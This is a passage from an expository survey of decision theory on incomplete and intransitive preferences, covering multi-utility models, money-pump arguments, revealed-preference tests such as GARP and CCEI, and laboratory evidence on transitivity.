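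Suppose a man puts the chance of rain somewhere between 30% and 60%, and cares only about his average winnings. A ticket that pays £100 if it rains is then worth between £30 and £60 to him. Under both rules he prefers £50 in cash to £45, and hesitates between the ticket and either sum. Bewley's rule treats this hesitation as a gap, so his preferences are incomplete but still transitive. The other rule treats it as indifference, which makes his preferences complete but intransitive, because he is indifferent between the ticket and each sum but not between the two sums.

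Raleigh is right that the pattern alone doesn't tell us which axiom to give up, but we can still ask what produces it. The coffee drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups because they taste the same to her. That can't explain Dora's case, because she sees how careers in music and law differ. She doesn't know how to weigh those differences against each other, which is better evidence that her preferences are incomplete than that she is indifferent.

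It is also unclear that the pattern is a problem for Dora. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) shows that the small-improvement argument is one of three possible arguments of this kind, and derives the exact rationality conditions under which they reveal incompleteness. It concludes that these arguments need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying preferences are complete. Dora's case makes this plausible. Her attitudes violate transitivity if her preferences are complete, but if they have gaps, they can be transitive, and she can sensibly choose either the clarinet or the better-paid law career.

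### Choosing without a best option

When Dora's preferences have gaps, there may be no option that is at least as good as every other, so a modeller can't tell her to choose one. The usual replacement is to choose any unbeaten option, meaning one for which she doesn't strictly prefer something else on the menu.

To see what such a model predicts, suppose Dora cares about pay and free time. She is sure that an hour of free time is worth between £10 and £20 to her, but she can't narrow it down further.

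| Job | Weekly pay | Free hours a week | Value at £10 an hour | Value at £20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | £1,000 | 20 | £1,200 | £1,400 |
| Better-paid law | £1,050 | 20 | £1,250 | £1,450 |
| Clarinet | £600 | 50 | £1,100 | £1,600 |
| Teaching | £800 | 33 | £1,130 | £1,460 |

The last two columns are two utility functions. Dora counts one job as at least as good as another exactly when both functions give it at least as high a number. If both functions rank two jobs in the same order, that order holds at every rate between £10 and £20, because the value of each job changes in a straight line as the rate rises. Better-paid law has a higher number than law in both columns, so she prefers it. The two functions rank the clarinet and each of the law jobs in opposite orders, so she has a gap there.

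The table also shows that Dora has no ranking when law pays between £900 and £1,200 a week. If law paid £1,200, it would match the clarinet at the higher rate and beat it at the lower one, so she would prefer law. If law paid £900 or less, she would prefer the clarinet.

Economists call this a *multi-utility representation*. On a finite set of options, every transitive weak preference has one if each option is at least as good as itself. The proof uses a theorem, cited in *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018), that any such preference can be extended to a full ranking without reversing or weakening a strict preference.

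- If x is at least as good as y, every full ranking that extends the preference agrees.
- If y is strictly preferred to x, every extension puts y above x.
- If there is a gap between x and y, we can first add the judgement that y is better, together with whatever follows from it by transitivity, and then extend the result. So at least one extension puts y above x.

We can give each extension a utility function. The original preference ranks x at least as highly as y exactly when every function does, so together the functions represent that preference. Clara's two functions are the rent and the length of the journey, each with a minus sign.

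### What the model no longer predicts

An analyst who knows Dora's two functions can't predict which unbeaten job she will take, or infer from her choice how she will trade money for time later. Suppose she chooses the clarinet over law, giving up £400 a week for 30 more free hours. If she valued time at a single rate, that rate would be at least £13.33 an hour, and she would refuse overtime at £12. If her preferences have a gap, she might accept the overtime the next day.

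Dora's responses to changes in pay are also harder to predict. A small rise for lawyers would persuade anyone who had been exactly indifferent to choose law, but Dora may ignore any rise of less than £200. A new option can also rule out one acceptable option without ruling out the other. If a better-paid law job is added to a choice between law and the clarinet, the original law job is no longer acceptable, but the clarinet still is. With an ordering, law and the clarinet could both have been acceptable only if they were tied, and the better-paid job would have ruled out both.

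A model in which Dora settles on one hourly rate and then maximises can be wrong whatever rate it uses, as the teaching job shows. She prefers none of the other jobs to teaching, so it is unbeaten, and she could take it without acting against any preference she has. But no single rate would lead her to teach, because law is worth more than teaching at any rate below about £15.38, and the clarinet is worth more at any rate above about £11.76.

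Some predictions hold even when preferences are incomplete. Dora will never take the law job when the same job is available at higher pay. If she prefers no other available job to a given one, that remains true when other jobs become unavailable.

Nishimura and Ok try to recover more by describing one person with two relations. One contains the rankings she is sure of, and it must be transitive but may have gaps. The other contains what she picks when she has to choose between two options, so it is complete but may have cycles. To link them, they require that if she would choose x over y, and is sure that y is at least as good as z, she would choose x over z. If Dora would take the clarinet over better-paid law, for instance, she must also be willing to take it over ordinary law. From a larger menu, she first discards every option that a sure preference rules out. She then chooses from the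 smallest group of remaining options in which she would pick each member over every remaining option outside the group. The model covers many kinds of hesitant behaviour, but different pairs of relations can fit the same choices, so her choices no longer identify a single preference.

### A money pump for people with gaps

Gaps in a person's preferences may also cost her money. Suppose Clara can rent flat A for £800 a month. The letting agent offers her flat B for £900 instead, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer A at £800. The agent then offers her A for £810, and she accepts because she doesn't prefer B at £900. She now pays £10 a month more for A than she needed to, although she never acted against a preference.

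She could have stayed with B, so *Money-Pump Arguments* doesn't regard the scheme as a plausible way to exploit her. The agent might simply let one flat instead of the other. Gustafsson first tries to show that Clara made a mistake, and then builds a scheme for a version of her who avoids it. He relies on four assumptions to locate the mistake.

- Anyone who knowingly ends up with a worse version of something they could have had has made an irrational series of choices.
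- An irrational series contains at least one irrational choice, unless the person's beliefs or preferences were already irrational.
- Only what the person can still reach matters to a choice.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person will in fact do later.

When Clara swapped B for the more expensive A, the cheaper A was gone, and she had no preference between the two flats that were left. The third assumption implies that this choice was not irrational, so her mistake must have been giving up the cheaper A in the first place. The fourth implies that giving it up would have been a mistake even if she had then stayed in B. So a rational person with gaps in her preferences doesn't give up an option when doing so might leave her with a worse version of it and can't lead to anything she prefers.

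This caution makes her exploitable. The agent now makes Clara up to four offers, and the series ends if she accepts one. If she refuses them all, she keeps A for £800.

| Offer | Accepting gives her | Refusing can lead to | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | B for £910 | A for £800 | Either, since she doesn't rank them |
| Third | B for £900 | B for £910 or A for £800 | Accept, since refusing risks a dearer B and can't lead to anything she prefers |
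| Second | A for £820 | B for £900 | Either, since she doesn't rank them |
| First | A for £810 | A for £820 or B for £900 | Accept, since refusing risks a dearer A and can't lead to anything she prefers |

She therefore pays an extra £10 a month for a flat she could have kept on its old terms. As with the pump against cycles, Gustafsson supports the reasoning with a proof by contradiction and assumes that there is no rational luck. His argument also requires that every gap can survive a small loss on either side, as Clara's can. He published a further version in 2025, "A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness", in the journal *Theory and Decision*.

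The precaution is the step most open to doubt. Suppose Clara knows that she never moves unless she prefers the new flat to the old one. If she moved to B for any reason, she would stay there, and she can predict this before she gives up A. It seems harsh to call the move a mistake because of a second move she knows she won't make. Gustafsson replies that he assumes nothing about what she expects to do. To escape his argument, she would have to claim that leaving B would be irrational, and that conflicts with the assumption that only what she can still reach matters.

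### Refusing to fall below what one has turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects that assumption in *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He suggests that people with gaps in their preferences should never choose an option they prefer less than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, Clara may swap A for B in the two-step scheme, but she may not then take A for £810, because she has turned down A for £800.

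The rule also protects Clara from the series of four offers. If she refuses A for £810, she may no longer take it for £820. If she refuses B for £900, she may no longer take it for £910. So once she refuses the first offer, she can end up only with B for £900 or A for £800. She considers B for £900 no worse than A for £810, and A for £800 better, so she has no reason to pay as a precaution.

A man with cyclic preferences could also avoid exploitation by keeping to a plan, but at some point he had to refuse a contract he preferred to the one he would get. Thornley's rule doesn't require this of Clara, provided that her preferences are transitive and she can always keep what she has. Suppose that she prefers a new offer to her present flat, but the rule forbids her to take it because she has turned down a third option that she prefers to the offer. By transitivity, she also prefers the third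 option to her flat. This case can't arise, because she would have had to either move into the flat after turning down the third option, which the rule forbids, or turn that option down while living in the flat, which she had no reason to do.

Gustafsson would object that the cheaper A is a sunk cost once it has gone. That is a good reason not to let it override a preference. It is a weaker reason to ignore it when Clara has no preference between the flats in front of her, because something has to settle the choice, and the past can settle it as well as a coin toss could. Thornley also doesn't have to show that rationality requires his rule, only that rationality permits it, as with keeping to a plan. Because Clara can follow the rule without acting against a preference, the money-pump argument for completeness is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences.

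One limit of the rule is that it can leave Clara worse off when her options depend on chance. Suppose the agent tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Clara must choose between A for £800 and B for £910, and if tails, between B for £900 and A for £810. She might take B on heads and A on tails. The rule permits both choices, because in neither case does she turn down anything better than what she takes. But the opposite choices would have given her the same even chance of each flat, at £10 a month less whichever she got. To avoid this, she has to apply the rule to whole plans, deciding before the toss what she will do in each case. The more varied the offers she might face, the more of her undecided comparisons she will have to settle in advance.

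Even in the simple case, the rule makes her behave more and more like someone with complete preferences. After she has turned down A for B, she acts as if she preferred B to any worse version of A. An observer who met her then might wrongly conclude that she has this preference. She would need to turn down a wide range of options before the rule constrained most of her choices.

This dispute sharpened because people who work on AI safety had often argued that capable AI agents will maximise expected utility, since agents that don't could be exploited. *There are no coherence theorems* objects that a theorem needs no substantive assumptions, whereas a money-pump argument needs several that may be false. The post also distinguishes philosophers' usual claim that rationality requires an agent to satisfy an axiom from the AI safety claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy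 it. The prediction that such agents will have complete preferences would fail if they could avoid losses by following Thornley's rule.

### Letting people decline to choose

Most choice experiments make people pick one option from each menu, so they can't directly show when someone has no ranking of the options. That person still has to pick one, and the choice looks like any other in the data. Economists have therefore tried letting people do something other than pick a single option.

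In a 2006 experiment, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let people pay a small amount to postpone a choice between lotteries. People who have a clear preference or are indifferent have no reason to pay for a delay, so the researchers concluded that preferences were significantly incomplete. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because some people may pay for a delay in the hope of thinking of something new.

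In a 2022 study using real goods, Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues forced one group to choose and let another defer the choice at a small cost. When people in the second group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of the first. We would expect this if some inconsistent choices come from people who had no ranking but had to choose anyway.

In an experiment published in 2017, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people to choose between the same two lotteries several times in a row. They told the participants beforehand that the question would be repeated, so forgetting can't explain a change of answer. A large majority still changed their answer at some point. People with gaps in their preferences might do this, but so might people who are indifferent, or people with complete preferences who like to hedge by spreading their choices over both lotteries. Adding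 a small bonus to one lottery would help to distinguish gaps from indifference. It would not so easily rule out hedging, because a person who wants a mixture may give up a small bonus to get one.

Forced answers do more damage when somebody uses them to build a rule that will decide for other people. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study this problem for automated decisions, such as who should receive a kidney. They model a person as having several priorities, each of which is a complete and transitive ranking of possible decision rules, and these priorities may disagree. In their running example, a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups. If one group contains 1,000 people and the other contains the respondent's mother, her priorities strongly favour opposite choices, which Flanigan and Si call conflict. If the trolley will hit either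 an old sandwich or a plastic bag, none of her priorities favours either choice, which they call indifference.

The standard statistical models in this field give each option a score and treat the answer as a noisy reading of the difference between the scores. If the respondent picks each side about half the time in both a terrible dilemma and a trivial one, the estimated scores are close in both cases and don't show which is which. A small change to the options would separate the two cases, much as the £10 rent cut separates Anna from Clara. Adding one more person to the 1,000 is unlikely to end the conflict in the terrible dilemma, but any slight reason to spare the sandwich should be enough to decide the trivial one.

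Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolve such conflicts in ways the model doesn't account for, such as always following one priority or answering at random. The model learned these people's preferences less accurately, with large losses on some measures and modest ones on others. When the simulated people could report that they were undecided, the model needed considerably fewer questions. Even a single answer option covering both conflict and indifference helped, because choosing it shows that the question lies close to a boundary between the person's decisions. These gains come from simulations, and real respondents may also say "undecided" because they are tired or don't want to admit what they think.

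Flanigan and Si also have a result about people who could answer every question. Suppose a respondent wants a rule that doesn't place its harms disproportionately on one group. Her preference in one trolley case then depends on what the rule does in all the others, which a question about a single case leaves out. Her answers may look inconsistent, and Flanigan and Si show that the strongest priorities of this kind can disappear from the data entirely. An "undecided" button wouldn't recover them, because she knows what she wants from the rule but is asked only about single cases.

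## Measuring how close observed choices come to an ordering

A person forced to choose between two options may prefer one, be indifferent, have no ranking of them, or click carelessly, and researchers can't tell which from a single answer. With enough answers, they can measure how far the person's choices are from fitting an ordering. In most experiments, people come close to an ordering, though few fit one exactly, and researchers who look for stable cycles rarely find them. These results count against Veit's claim that the assumption of transitive orderings lacks real-world support.

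Economists usually study how people divide a budget when prices change, while psychologists more often ask people to choose between the same two options many times. Both have to allow for mistakes, because people whose preferences form an ordering can still make them.

### Baskets that contradict each other

Suppose Elsa spends £10 a week on tea and coffee. In the first week, a packet of tea costs £1 and a packet of coffee £2, and she buys two packets of tea and four of coffee. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys four packets of tea and two of coffee.

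| Week | Cost of 2 tea and 4 coffee | Cost of 4 tea and 2 coffee | What Elsa buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £10 | £8 | 2 tea and 4 coffee |
| Second | £8 | £10 | 4 tea and 2 coffee |

Each week she could have bought the other week's basket and had £2 left to spend on more tea or coffee. If she always likes more of both, each purchase reveals a strict preference for the basket she took. The two preferences contradict each other, so she violates WARP. For budget choices, WARP is violated when two baskets are each revealed preferred to the other and at least one preference is strict. This version allows for ties, and *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) calls it the weak generalized axiom to distinguish it from the one Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938.

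Farid has £2 a day to spend on fruit.

| Day | Apple | Pear | Plum | What Farid buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £2 | £1 | £3 | One apple |
| Tuesday | £3 | £2 | £1 | One pear |
| Wednesday | £1 | £3 | £2 | One plum |

On Monday he bought the apple when he could have afforded the pear but not the plum, so he revealed a preference for the apple over the pear. On Tuesday he revealed a preference for the pear over the plum, and on Wednesday for the plum over the apple. No two of his purchases contradict each other, so he satisfies the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), but the three preferences form a cycle.

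The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) excludes such cycles. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) defines it in terms of the prices pᵢ and the basket xᵢ that the person bought on each occasion i. Basket xᵢ is directly revealed preferred to xⱼ if xⱼ would have cost no more than xᵢ at prices pᵢ, and strictly so if it would have cost less. GARP requires that if a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from xᵢ to xⱼ, then xⱼ is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to xᵢ.

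### Afriat's theorem

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if somebody maximising a utility function could have made them. The function can always be continuous and concave, and it can always give a higher number to a basket with more of everything. The theorem also gives a third equivalent condition, which a computer can check directly. It must be possible to find a number Uᵢ for each basket and a positive number λᵢ for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions,

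Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

Here Uᵢ is the utility of basket i, λⱼ is the value of an extra pound on occasion j, and pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) is how much more basket i would have cost on occasion j than basket j, which the person bought. If basket i would have been £1 cheaper, its utility must be lower than basket j's by at least the value of £1 on that occasion.

For Farid, the pear's utility must therefore be at least λ₁ below the apple's, the plum's at least λ₂ below the pear's, and the apple's at least λ₃ below the plum's. Adding the three conditions gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃), which is impossible because every λ is positive, so no utility function fits his purchases.

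We have to assume that people like to have more, because otherwise we could explain any purchases by supposing that the buyer was indifferent among all baskets. A person can pass the test without having an ordering. Someone with gaps in their preferences might happen to choose consistently, and so might someone who follows a simple rule, such as spending everything on the cheapest good.

### How much of the budget is at stake

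GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so someone who slips once in 50 choices fails just as someone who makes all 50 at random does. Economists therefore also report Afriat's *critical cost-efficiency index* (CCEI). They shrink every budget by the same proportion and count an alternative as affordable only if it fits the smaller budget. The CCEI is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which no GARP violations remain.

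Elsa's alternative basket cost £8 of her £10 budget each week. If we shrink her budgets to 80%, that basket costs her whole budget, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference and her CCEI is 0.8. Farid's alternatives each cost £1 out of £2, so his CCEI is 0.5. The usual interpretation is that a person wastes up to 1 minus the CCEI of their budget through inconsistency, which is up to 20% for Elsa and 50% for Farid.

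A long cycle may lower the index only slightly, because the cycle disappears as soon as one of its links does. If the apple had cost £1.90 on Wednesday, Farid's CCEI would have been 0.95, even though he would still have passed over fruit at half the price on the other two days. Across a whole set of choices, the single worst cycle determines the score, so one severe cycle can make it low even if the other choices are consistent.

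### Why two goods are not enough

Many experiments use only two goods so that people can choose a point on a line on a screen. But with two goods, anyone who violates GARP also violates WARP, so there are no cases like Farid's. The reason is easiest to see in a cycle of three baskets with no exact ties.

1. Suppose a buyer takes basket M when she could afford P, takes P when she could afford Q, and takes Q when she could afford M. One of the three has a ratio of the two goods that lies between the other two ratios. Let it be M.
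2. Some blend of P and Q has the same ratio as M. Call it N. It is simply a larger or smaller version of M.
3. Suppose N is larger. When the buyer took P, she could also afford Q, so she could afford any blend of the two, including N, and therefore M as well. But she took M when she could afford P, so those two choices violate WARP.
4. Suppose N is smaller. When she took Q, she could afford M, so N would have cost less than her budget. Q cost her whole budget, so P, the other part of the blend, must have cost less than that. But she took P when she could afford Q, so those two choices violate WARP.

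Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that when people choose between baskets of two goods, any longer cycle in their choices includes two choices that directly contradict each other. The argument fails with three goods because a blend of two baskets may not have the same proportions as the third basket. Two-good experiments can show whether people's choices fit an ordering, but not whether a failure comes specifically from intransitivity.

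### Tests that a random buyer would pass

To learn anything from people passing a test, we need to know how often they would pass by choosing at random. Suppose a buyer with Elsa's two budgets randomly picks what share of her money to spend on tea each week. She violates WARP only if she spends less than a third on tea in the first week and less than a third on coffee in the second. The chance of both is 1 in 9, so a buyer with no preferences would pass 8 times out of 9.

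Crawford and Tian use a measure of this kind proposed by Reinhard Selten, the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP. In their example with two budgets and two goods, the share is about 82%, and adding a third good raises it to about 95%. They prove that for any fixed number of choices, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying and stay within fixed bounds.

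The reason is that every cycle includes at least one link between two occasions where goods were more expensive on average, relative to the buyer's income, on the first than on the second, yet on the first she could still have afforded the basket she bought on the second. That basket must have consisted mainly of the goods that were not more expensive on the first occasion. A buyer who spreads her money at random over many goods seldom ends up with such a basket, for much the same reason that 1,000 tosses of a coin seldom give 700 heads.

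More choices make the test harder to pass. With fifty budgets, 1,225 pairs of choices could contradict each other, and there could also be longer cycles. Economists still use the check that Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987. They simulate buyers who choose at random from the same budgets as the real buyers and count how many fail the test.

### Fifty budgets each

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applies these tests to data from an experiment that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014. In each of 50 rounds, 154 people divided a budget among three accounts whose tokens had different prices. Only one account would pay out. Participants knew that one of the accounts had a one-in-three chance, but not how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two. At the end, the experimenters paid them for one round drawn at random.

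Only 20 of the 154 people (13.0%) were perfectly consistent. The table ranks participants separately in each column, from most to least consistent.

| Position in the ranking | Pairwise reversals | Cycles of any length | Share of budget at stake (1 − CCEI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way down | 2 | 2 | 0.9% |
| Halfway | 4 | 10 | 3.6% |
| Three-quarters | 9 | 262 | 7.6% |
| Nine-tenths | 16 | 111,506 | 13.6% |

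The number of cycles is a poor measure of how inconsistent people are. A few reversals can combine with consistent choices to form many cycles, so somebody with 16 reversals may have more than 100,000. The CCEI is more useful, and by that measure half the participants wasted at most 3.6% of their budgets.

Because there were three accounts, Dembo and colleagues could also look for cycles like Farid's. Twenty-five participants (16.2%) had at least one cycle that contained no pairwise reversal, but all of them had pairwise reversals elsewhere, so nobody violated GARP without also violating WARP. For all but four participants, removing the pairwise reversals required shrinking the budgets just as much as removing every cycle did. Requiring transitivity therefore added almost nothing to the measured inconsistency. However, *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) cites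 an experiment in which a significant fraction of people satisfied WARP but not GARP.

*Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment with 168 people, in which all three accounts had a known one-in-three chance. The results were very similar, with a median loss of 3.2%. Economists have spent decades relaxing the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which governs how people should value gambles, while continuing to assume an ordering. In this experiment, most people's departures from independence were small compared with their departures from ordering or from the rule against choosing a plainly inferior gamble.

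That last rule matters because consistent choices can still be foolish. Someone who always put all her tokens in the first account, whatever the prices, would have a CCEI of 1. But if a second account was just as likely to pay out and its tokens cost half as much, she could have had twice as many for the same money. When Dembo and colleagues required the ordering to avoid plainly inferior allocations and to treat the two uncertain accounts alike, the number of perfectly consistent people in the first experiment fell from 20 to one.

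### Gaps or slips

Dembo and colleagues interpret pairwise reversals as evidence of incomplete preferences, and cycles without reversals as evidence of intransitive ones. They reason that a person who maximises a complete preference on every budget satisfies WARP, even if that preference is intransitive. If they are right, most of the inconsistency in their experiments comes from incomplete preferences.

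The reasoning is valid only for people who always choose what they prefer. Elsa could have a complete ordering and still misread a price label, and we would observe the same two baskets. A pairwise reversal therefore shows that a person either lacks a complete ordering or failed to choose by it. To decide between these explanations, we need evidence that would result from an incomplete ordering but not from mistakes in choosing.

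The pattern of violations doesn't help much. A reversal needs only two conflicting choices, whereas a cycle like Farid's needs three comparisons that form a loop without any two of them conflicting directly. We should therefore expect careless clicking, too, to produce many reversals and few pure cycles. The size of the losses isn't decisive either. Imprecise clicks on a three-dimensional graph could easily explain the median participant's loss of 3.6%. They are a less believable explanation for the losses of more than 13% among a tenth of the participants, but those people may have been guessing.

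Showing people their conflicting choices and asking whether they want to change them would be more informative. Someone who had made a mistake would normally correct one of the choices, while someone with a gap in their preferences might see nothing to correct. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) did something similar for choices between gambles in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They asked people which axioms they wanted to follow and which gambles they preferred, then let them revise any conflicting answers. Among the patterns with a clear interpretation, roughly 70% of the violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

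This is a good reason not to dismiss every violation as a slip. But the figures cover several axioms of choice under risk, and people may stand by some violations much more firmly than others. A similar experiment on reversals like Elsa's would also have to distinguish people with incomplete preferences from those who are indifferent or can't be bothered to revise, perhaps by adding a small bonus to one of the baskets. Until somebody does this, error explains the reversals at least as well as incompleteness does.

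### Dutch volunteers and Danish shoppers

Most participants in such experiments are students. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi and colleagues gave a similar task to more than 1,000 members of a representative panel of Dutch households. Each person made 25 choices between two accounts. The average CCEI was about 0.88, so people wasted up to 12% of their budgets on average. Among otherwise similar people, each standard deviation increase in the score was associated with 15% to 19% more wealth. This suggests that the index measures something that persists outside the experiment. But because there were only two accounts, the scores provide no separate information about transitivity.

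*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (Crawford and Pless, 2026) studies real purchases, which involve far more than two goods. The data cover 1,664 Danish households that scanned the barcodes of everything they bought in 2015. The average household shopped on about 129 days and bought nearly 490 different products.

Crawford and Pless conclude that the average household wastes almost half of its day-to-day budget, far more than people did in the experiments. This estimate is hard to accept at face value for two reasons. First, a household that buys washing powder on Monday has no use for more on Tuesday, whatever the price, and its members may take turns to shop. Like the diner who took salad after eating a steak, such a household may look inconsistent only because the analyst treats different situations as the same. Second, the researchers observe a product's price only when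 the household buys it, so on an average shopping day they lack the prices of 98% of the products the household bought during the year.

Crawford and Pless reply that an artefact of the data would not vary systematically with how people feel. Households that reported stress or financial worry made more consistent purchases than others in similar circumstances. This is some evidence that the measure captures a real difference between households, but not necessarily a difference in how much they waste. Worried people may buy a narrower and more regular range of goods, which would make their purchases easier to fit with a single utility function.

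### The same question many times

Budget experiments rarely offer anyone the same choice twice, so they provide little direct information about how often people contradict themselves by accident. To measure this, psychologists repeat their questions. Let P(a, b) be the share of occasions on which a person takes a when offered a and b. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if P(a, b) and P(b, c) are both at least one half, then so is P(a, c). In other words, a person's usual choices should not form a cycle.

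A person can break this rule without ever having intransitive preferences. Suppose a woman has one of three rankings in mind each time she chooses, all equally likely.

| Her ranking, best first | Offered a and b | Offered b and c | Offered c and a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | a | b | a |
| b, c, a | b | b | c |
| c, a, b | a | c | c |

She chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two-thirds of the time. Her usual choices form a cycle even though every ranking in the table is transitive. The arithmetic is the same as for the three ministers and the defence budget, except that here one person changes her mind, whereas the ministers disagree with each other.

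A better test for people whose rankings change is the *triangle inequality*, which requires that

P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1.

If a woman's ranking puts a above b on two-thirds of occasions and b above c on two-thirds, both must be true on at least one-third. Transitivity requires her to put a above c on those occasions, so P(a, c) must be at least one-third. In the example it is exactly one-third, and the inequality just holds. If she had chosen a over b, b over c and c over a three-quarters of the time each, the left side would have been 1¼, and no mixture of transitive rankings could have explained her choices.

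Researchers who pool the answers of different people can make the same mistake. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. The analysis first treats the answers as one typical person's and applies a stricter rule, *strong stochastic transitivity*. By this rule, someone who usually prefers a to b and b to c should choose a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices. The typical person should have chosen a KitKat over fruit snacks at least 83.9% of the time, but did so only 61.3% of the time, and 41.8% of all triples of snacks broke the rule. Differences between people's tastes were enough to explain all of these violations.

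### Tversky's eight students

Tversky's 1969 experiment is the most famous evidence that individuals have intransitive preferences. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Neighbouring chances looked almost the same, so anyone following a lexicographic semiorder, a rule that ignores small differences in chance, would choose in a cycle.

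He began with 18 students and kept the eight who seemed inclined to choose this way in a preliminary session. Each then answered every question 20 times. Tversky concluded that most of them violated weak stochastic transitivity. His selection was reasonable for showing that such people exist, but we can't treat the proportion among the eight as an estimate for people in general.

Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985. Tversky had used a standard statistical test that isn't valid for hypotheses that require several probabilities to lie on particular sides of one half. A person whose true probability is exactly one half will often appear to be on the wrong side, just as a fair coin lands heads 12 or more times in 20 about a quarter of the time. With an appropriate test, Iverson and Falmagne found a significant violation in only one of the eight students.

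In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test if people's rankings change, so even a statistically significant violation would not show that anyone has intransitive preferences. They argued that such a claim requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt, which nobody had yet provided. They reconsidered Tversky's results and those of more than 20 other studies of people and animals, using models in which each choice comes from some transitive ranking, and found many of the results consistent with transitive preferences.

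### Separating errors from preferences

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum agrees that intransitive preferences are rare, but he has criticised this way of showing it, because people who are never transitive can satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose a man prefers a to b, b to c and c to a half the time, and has the reverse preferences the other half. Each of his choice probabilities is one half, so he passes both tests.

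The method also assumes that a person's answers are independent of one another and that the probability of each answer stays the same throughout the experiment. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky Decision Making*, found instead that answers to different questions were not independent and that people chose plainly inferior gambles less often as the experiment went on.

Birnbaum prefers a *true and error model*, which uses whole patterns of answers instead of separate averages for each question. Participants answer each question at least twice in a session. The model assumes that their true preferences don't change within the session, so if someone answers the same question differently, at least one of the answers must be an error. Someone who errs with probability e on a question will give two different answers to it with probability 2e(1 − e), so if this happens 18%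 of the time, e is 10%.

We can calculate how often errors alone would produce a cycle. Suppose someone has the true ranking a, b, c, answers each of the three pairwise questions twice, and errs 10% of the time. The chance of a cycle in one set of three answers is 9%, but the chance of giving the same cyclic answers both times is less than 1%. Someone whose true preferences form a cycle, with the same error rate, would give those cyclic answers both times with a 53% chance. An experimenter can therefore distinguish errors from cyclic preferences fairly quickly by looking for cycles that people repeat.

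In the 2016 experiment, Birnbaum and colleagues found that very few participants, if any, had truly intransitive preferences. *Risky decision making* also reports that three earlier attempts had failed to reproduce the intransitive behaviour, and that few of their participants followed a lexicographic semiorder, the type of rule Tversky had in mind. One of these attempts, *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, used the same values in several sets of gambles, so that a person with a fixed threshold should show cycles in more than one set. Only one of 136 participants did so in the way a lexicographic semiorder predicts.

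The best candidates for genuine cycles come from lotteries that Butler and Pogrebna designed around the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. They asked 100 people about each of 11 triples of lotteries twice. Fitting a true and error model to their data still gives convincing evidence of intransitivity in three of the triples. But these cycles run opposite to the direction Butler and Pogrebna predicted, so people were not simply choosing whichever lottery was more likely to pay more. Unpredicted cycles give weaker support to any particular theory of intransitive preferences, though they still count against transitivity.

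*Dominance and transitivity* extends this research with a more general model of errors and suggests that the questions themselves may affect the answers. In the previous experiment, five people repeatedly chose gambles that were safer but plainly worse than the alternative. All five also preferred safe gambles elsewhere in the study. The proposed explanation is that a long series of similar questions led them to adopt the rule "take the safe one". Tests of transitivity also use long series of similar questions, so some of the cycles found in the laboratory may come from rules that people would not use elsewhere.

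### Fast answers and single answers

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses response times to distinguish genuine nontransitive preferences from errors. People usually decide slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when they are most likely to choose the option they like less. If a cycle came from errors, we would expect at least one of its choices to be slow, so a cycle made up entirely of fast choices is harder to explain as error. The paper concludes that a sizeable proportion of the transitivity violations in two sets of data reflect genuine preferences.

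This is compatible with Birnbaum's results, because the two measure different things. If only a few people in a hundred ever show a cycle that isn't an obvious accident, a sizeable share of those cycles can be genuine even though almost everybody is transitive. One weakness of the method is that people sometimes answer quickly because they aren't paying attention.

When each question is asked only once, even a low error rate can account for cycles in people's choices. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) describes polls in which 76 people compared ways of dividing a public budget among three purposes. Sixty-nine (90.8%) made no intransitive choices in any group of comparisons. One of the other seven chose 25–50–25 over 42–32–26, 42–32–26 over 25–32–43, and 25–32–43 over 25–50–25. Someone answering three such questions at random would avoid a cycle three times in four, so the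 test is lenient. But a transitive person who errs on one answer in ten would produce a cycle 9% of the time, which is enough to account for all seven people who failed.

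## Conditions that bring choices closer to an ordering

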